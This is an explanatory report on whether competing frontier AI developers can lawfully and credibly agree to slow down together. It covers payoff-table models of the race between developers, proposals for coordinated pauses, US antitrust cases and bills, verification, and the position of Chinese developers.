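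Signers of public letters give up less, and colleagues and legislators can see how many people share a concern. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed one in July 2026, asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. In the 2023 crisis, by contrast, staff used a letter to defeat the people who were supposed to supervise the company. Employees' power improves safety only when enough of them want safety and believe the evidence of danger.

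### Why researchers' own values matter

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, distinguished two kinds of measures in *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Extrinsic measures use rules or rewards to make researchers build safer AI even if they don't want to, while intrinsic measures make them want to. He thought earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures, and that intrinsic ones were at least as important. Researchers' attitudes can also determine whether a rule works. Those who resent a rule may look for ways round it or do the minimum, while those who share its purpose will apply it sensibly in cases its writers didn't foresee.

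A badly designed rule can weaken good motives. In an experiment in Israel, some day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. A developer might similarly come to treat a $1 million fine as the price of skipping a test. Baum concluded that anyone who wants safer AI should study the social psychology of researchers, including whom they trust and how they react to criticism. Researchers may resist a safety rule less if colleagues they respect helped to write it than if the same rule comes from a politician who calls them reckless.

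Baum was writing when AI research was a much smaller business, and good values have since proved insufficient. Anthropic's founders cared enough about safety to leave OpenAI and start their own company, but in 2026 they still dropped their strictest promise because of competition. A company can also lose its values when researchers resign over safety, as Jan Leike did from OpenAI in May 2024, because the people who stay are those who minded less. But Baum did not claim that intrinsic measures could replace rules. Even in the nuclear industry, peer pressure among operators worked partly because a regulator backed it up.

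The embedded evaluators at Anthropic will need this kind of help from the staff. Six people cannot follow the work of thousands, so much of what they find will depend on employees telling them where to look. Employees probably won't do that if they think safety is somebody else's job, and they may not if they fear for their careers. SB 53 protects reports to managers and to state and federal authorities, but it does not mention outside evaluators. Legislators could add evaluators to the list, and Anthropic could promise its staff the same protection without waiting for a law.

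## Can competing developers agree to slow down together?

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. If all the leading developers slowed down together, each could keep its place and spend the extra time on safety. In September 2026, leaders of four AI companies publicly supported some version of this idea. They had announced no joint agreement by early December, perhaps partly because US law could treat one as an illegal conspiracy.

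### Why both companies carry on

Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down for a year or continue at full speed. The table scores each outcome from 0 to 10 by how much each company's managers would like it, considering both profit and the risk of disaster. A's score comes first.

| | B slows down | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
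| A carries on | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both companies prefer a joint slowdown (6 each) to a race (3 each), because they end up level either way and the slowdown is safer. But A does better by carrying on, both if B slows down (8 instead of 6) and if B carries on (3 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so both carry on and get 3 each, just as both developers cut safety in the earlier example.

Now suppose each company promises to slow down only while the other does, and each can see immediately whether the other has kept its promise. A can no longer get 8 by carrying on while B slows down, because B would speed up again at once. A also no longer risks getting 0. The only outcomes left are 6 each and 3 each, so both slow down.

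Nobody can check on an AI company that quickly. Let v be the chance that an inspector catches a cheat early enough for the honest company to catch up, which leaves both with 3. If the inspector misses it, the cheat gets 8. Cheating on an honest rival then scores, on average,

3v + 8(1 − v) = 8 − 5v

This is less than 6 when v is more than 0.4, so in this example the inspector can miss more than half of all cheating and the promises still work.

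Askell and colleagues give five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to numbers in the table: companies gain a lot from slowing down together (the 6), get little from racing (the 3), lose little by slowing down alone (the 0), and gain little by carrying on alone (the 8). The fifth is trust, meaning how likely each company thinks the other is to cooperate. Companies need less trust when the other four conditions are better.

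Without an inspector, no amount of trust would make A slow down. But suppose an inspector catches 80 percent of cheating. A company that is honest while its rival cheats now gets 2.4 on average instead of 0, and one that cheats on an honest rival gets 4 instead of 8. Two cheats still get 3 each. If p is the chance that B is honest, A should be honest when

6p + 2.4(1 − p) > 4p + 3(1 − p)

A does better by keeping its promise if p, the probability that B keeps its own, is more than about 23 percent. This can be the case even when A thinks B will probably cheat.

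The example is optimistic in two ways. Frontier developers have several rivals, and if A has four that are each 90 percent likely to keep their promises, the chance that all four keep them is about 66 percent. The example also assumes the companies agree that the danger is serious. If B's managers think it is small, they might score a race at 5 and a joint slowdown at 4, and a promise from A would not change their decision to race.

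### Pausing after a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have worked out what such promises might look like for AI. Their proposal is a coordinated pause, an agreement among developers to stop specified work under shared conditions. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how it would work:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
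2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

When OpenAI could not rule out that the model Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking, it restricted its own work. Under the scheme, Anthropic, Google and any other participant with a similar model would have had to pause as well.

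The notice to rivals protects a developer that tests honestly. Suppose it is two months ahead and a failed test stops its work for three months. If it pauses alone, it ends up a month behind. If its rivals pause for the same three months, it is still two months ahead, so it has less reason to choose an easy test or explain away a bad result. But rivals also learn from the notice what the developer's best AI model can do, and in the race model this knowledge often makes teams take more risk.

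Versions of the scheme differ in what makes a developer pause. In the last row of the table, the law requires developers to pause.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Main weakness | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides to, under public pressure | Rivals may carry on | Low |
| Formal agreement | It has promised the other developers | A court may call the promise illegal | High |
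| Shared auditor | It has a contract with an auditor, who tests everyone's models and triggers pauses | One company's failed test still stops another company's work | Medium |
| Legal requirement | The law makes it | Congress has to pass the law | Very low |

Voluntary pauses barely change developers' incentives, and they have a poor record. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused, probably because none could be confident that the others would too.

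### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons, because they nearly always hurt customers. These include price-fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output.

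Felstead argues that a court might well put a coordinated pause in the second group, since direct competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits automatically. In that case, however, the Court applied the balancing test to a college sports association's limits on televised football, because a league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things. The association still lost. Developers could argue that safe frontier AI also needs some agreement between competitors, but no court has ruled on this.

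Safety may not count for much even under the balancing test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition is good for the public, so a court could not accept that it was too dangerous for one industry.

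Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because the people inside a collapsing building are often not the engineer's clients either. The size of the harm may be a better argument, but the Court did not say that the rule changes when the danger is large enough.

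Plaintiffs must first prove that there was an agreement. A developer that pauses on its own has not made one, and courts generally allow competitors to watch and copy each other. But the things that make a joint pause credible, which are a written commitment, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help to prove that an agreement existed and what it covered. The inspector in the payoff example makes cheating unprofitable, but also keeps records that a plaintiff's lawyers could demand. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but rivals would have little reason to rely on it.

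Developers that agree to slow down together could owe large damages, because customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a six-month slowdown had reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 10 percent for 50 million people. Their losses would be $600 million, and the companies would owe $1.8 billion. The largest developers could pay that, but their lawyers would hesitate to approve a plan that risked years of litigation.

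OpenAI's charter already commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before it does. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) points out that OpenAI could legally stop competing on its own, but assisting the other company would require that company's consent, and the two might then be restricting output together. He also doubts that the promise will ever take effect, because OpenAI has not defined which projects would qualify.

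### Sharing information and limiting development

Developers can share a good deal of safety information without promising to slow development. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share information about risks. Neither SpaceX's AI division nor any start-up is a member. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models in 2025, and nobody is known to have sued them for it.

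This work is more limited than it could be, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which a company trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it. People who had helped shape a bill on the subject wrote the article, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but Meserole was describing what his own members did.

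Many antitrust specialists think the law already leaves enough room for developers to cooperate on safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that developers have several ways to do so, with different degrees of legal protection (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a special exemption, although they were asked about slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities. The most common view was that the balancing test can deal with narrow safety cooperation and that the government should give companies clearer guidance. One expert suggested a standards body, while another warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out.

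These experts are probably right about sharing test methods and incident reports, which does not reduce what anyone sells. They are less convincing about a joint slowdown. A law that encourages joint research guarantees that courts will apply the balancing test and limits damages to actual losses, but Felstead notes that it excludes agreements to restrict output. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but the answer often takes months, and even a favorable one would not stop customers or state governments from suing. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that officials may weigh safety against lost competition at all, because of the *Professional Engineers* ruling.

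An agreement could also delay releases without stopping research. Just Security gives the example of a US executive order that asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. Several developers might allow 90 days if their rivals did the same, but an agreement to delay products would worry antitrust lawyers. Clear permission for modest delays like this would be useful even if Congress never allowed a full pause.

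### The campaign of 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic had written, in an essay about AI that designs its own successors, that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. The wording, "We expect that we would," is weaker than a promise, but it was unusual for a leading company to say this about its most valuable work.

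Members of Congress were already looking for a way around the antitrust problem. On 18 June, the Republican Bob Latta offered an amendment that would exempt some cooperation on AI safety from antitrust law, including coordinated delays (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a similar amendment to the annual defence bill, which appears in the Congressional Record for 13 July 2026. Ten days later they introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its House companion had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

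The Schiff-Banks bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI to reduce certain risks. These include help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers. Before a joint delay began, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict, but they would not need its approval. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. The government could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk.

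These conditions should make the exemption hard to abuse, but they may also make it hard to rely on. A joint slowdown that protects the public may also protect the leading company's position. A plaintiff could argue that protecting that position was a substantial part of the slowdown's purpose, and a court might not decide for years. Latta's version gives companies even less certainty, because they would lose the exemption if the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive. The Senate bill also sets no time limit on a delay and keeps the companies' notices from the public. A limit of, say, six months, with a published summary, would reassure critics without making a real safety delay much harder.

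*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July signed by more than 1,100 AI company employees, called for international action and described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Many of the signers knew this pressure from their own work, so the letter is decent evidence that developers face roughly the incentives in the payoff table. It does not show that the signers' employers would accept a binding agreement.

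Amodei took up the idea of pacing on 12 September and said it did not mean halting development. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, embedded evaluators make it possible to verify promises about pace. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

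Amodei also explains why he did not support a pause in 2023. The models of that time had little ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he thought researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. Today's models show many of the problems researchers need to study, and he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reply to the complaint that a pause would just waste time, but it depends on developers moving people and computers to safety work during the slowdown, which an agreement would need to require.

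OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI division, all responded favourably the same day. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, but Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work on making AI safer.

Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

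The lawsuit looks weak, because four executives can publicly support an idea without agreeing to act on it, and none of them had announced a shared limit or a start date. But the suit showed that Felstead's warning was realistic, since the companies faced a class action before they had drafted an agreement. Amodei's fellow executives now have a reason to be vaguer in public about what they would do if others slowed down, which makes conditional promises less useful.

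Washington was mostly hostile to an antitrust exemption. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October, the administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", or trying to protect themselves from competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The same report described the companies' request as broad, though Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

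Opponents of the administration were suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they also proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The suspicion is reasonable, because the leading companies would benefit if they could agree to spend less on competing and all keep their lead. But a company might sincerely ask for both regulation and an exemption if it expects Congress to take two years to pass a law and wants permission to cooperate until then. The companies' willingness to accept time limits, outside inspectors and public reporting in exchange for an exemption would be a good test of their sincerity.

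The antitrust exemption came closest to becoming law as part of the defence bill. Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*) reported that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, before negotiations. No exemption is known to have become law by early December. Individual companies had restrained themselves, but each presented this as its own decision. Anthropic, for example, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

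### Starting, checking and ending a slowdown

Anthropic acknowledged in its essay that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Legal permission would not settle these questions. Askell and colleagues warn that if an agreement is unclear, companies cannot tell whether a rival has broken it, so they may punish a rival that complied or fail to stop one that cheated.

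A failed safety test is an attractive trigger because developers stop only when there is evidence of danger. But developers would be under pressure to choose easy tests. A fixed wait, like the one Amodei wants Congress to consider, avoids this problem because an inspector only has to check dates and records of use. A fixed wait would sometimes delay harmless models, but that seems acceptable while safety tests are so unreliable.

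The largest training runs are the easiest for inspectors to check because they need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Other progress is harder to see. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, as in Anthropic's example, an agreement that froze only computing power would still allow a threefold gain from better algorithms. To limit algorithmic progress too, inspectors would have to watch small experiments and the work of AI agents, which probably requires evaluators inside each company. Companies will only allow this if they trust the evaluators not to pass secrets to competitors.

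Companies will also disagree about when to end a pause. The leader wants to resume as soon as possible, while a follower whose weaker models are not subject to the pause can use the time to catch up. A narrower lead can reduce safety as well as the leader's profit. In the first example from the race model, the leader's safety was 0.4 and the chance of disaster was 60 percent. If a pause lets the follower close half the gap, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Just to bring the risk back to 60 percent, the pause would have to halve the speed that developers lose by being careful.

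A pause is therefore more useful if it slows everybody near the frontier by about the same amount, or if researchers use it to make safety much cheaper. It also needs someone other than the competitors to decide when it ends. For example, it could expire after 90 days unless an independent body renews it. This would prevent a temporary safety measure from becoming a permanent cartel, but work might resume before anyone has fixed the problem. The body could reduce that risk by starting its review well before the deadline.

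### Chinese developers

An agreement between American companies would not bind their Chinese rivals. Meserole testified that the US lead over foreign models had once been 12 to 18 months, but that distillation had helped narrow it to between four and six. With a five-month lead, American developers who stopped completely for six months would end up a month behind Chinese developers working at their normal speed. If the Americans worked at half speed for those six months instead, they would still be two months ahead. This is a strong practical reason to prefer pacing to a complete stop.

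A pause would shrink the American lead less if followers depend on the leader's models. If Chinese developers had no new American models to distil and could progress at only 60 percent of their normal speed, they would gain 3.6 months during a complete six-month American stop, and the American lead would still be 1.4 months. Nobody has a good measurement of the true figure, so this is only weak reassurance, but it suggests that limits on release could slow followers as well as leaders. Just Security adds that American companies would have to coordinate such limits, because access to any one of several comparable models could be enough for distillation.

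A better solution would include Chinese developers, as Anthropic's condition about several countries implies. They may have less to gain than the leading companies, since a freeze would keep them behind. They might prefer a slowdown that let them catch up somewhat, but American companies and officials would like that less. The Chinese government might also ask for something in return, such as access to better chips.

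Verification between hostile governments is difficult but has precedents. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors spent 13 years monitoring the gates of a missile factory in each other's country. AI models would be harder to monitor this way, because someone can copy them over a cable, whereas a missile has to leave the factory by road or rail. Inspectors would probably do better to count chips and monitor large data centres, though this would miss some algorithmic progress. Amodei supports attempting global coordination as far as possible and wants governments to take verification seriously.

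### What a legal requirement would change

The antitrust problem would mostly disappear if the law required developers to slow down. Felstead explains that a company obeying a binding law is plainly not conspiring with its competitors. Each developer would slow down because it had to, whatever the others had promised. The law would also cover companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, and it could give inspectors legal powers and punish cheating. In the payoff table, a large enough fine for carrying on would make slowing down the better choice even for a company that did not trust its rivals.

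Informal approval from officials would not protect developers as an act of Congress could. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high. The companies said federal officials had known about and approved the scheme, but the Court held that this would not give them immunity. A White House promise not to object to a joint slowdown would therefore be much weaker protection than a statute, and it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

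Some legal risk would remain. If the law required a 60-day wait and the companies privately agreed on 120, they could not use the law to defend the extra 60 days. A treaty with China would also need domestic laws to make companies follow it. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to providing the necessary power, because it would let a regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. But Congress has not passed it, and in June Felstead thought legislation was the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

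Antitrust law generally allows competitors to jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The subscribers who sued over the September statements accept that the companies may do this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX could therefore draft a common proposal for a compulsory slowdown and take it to Congress without first getting an antitrust exemption.
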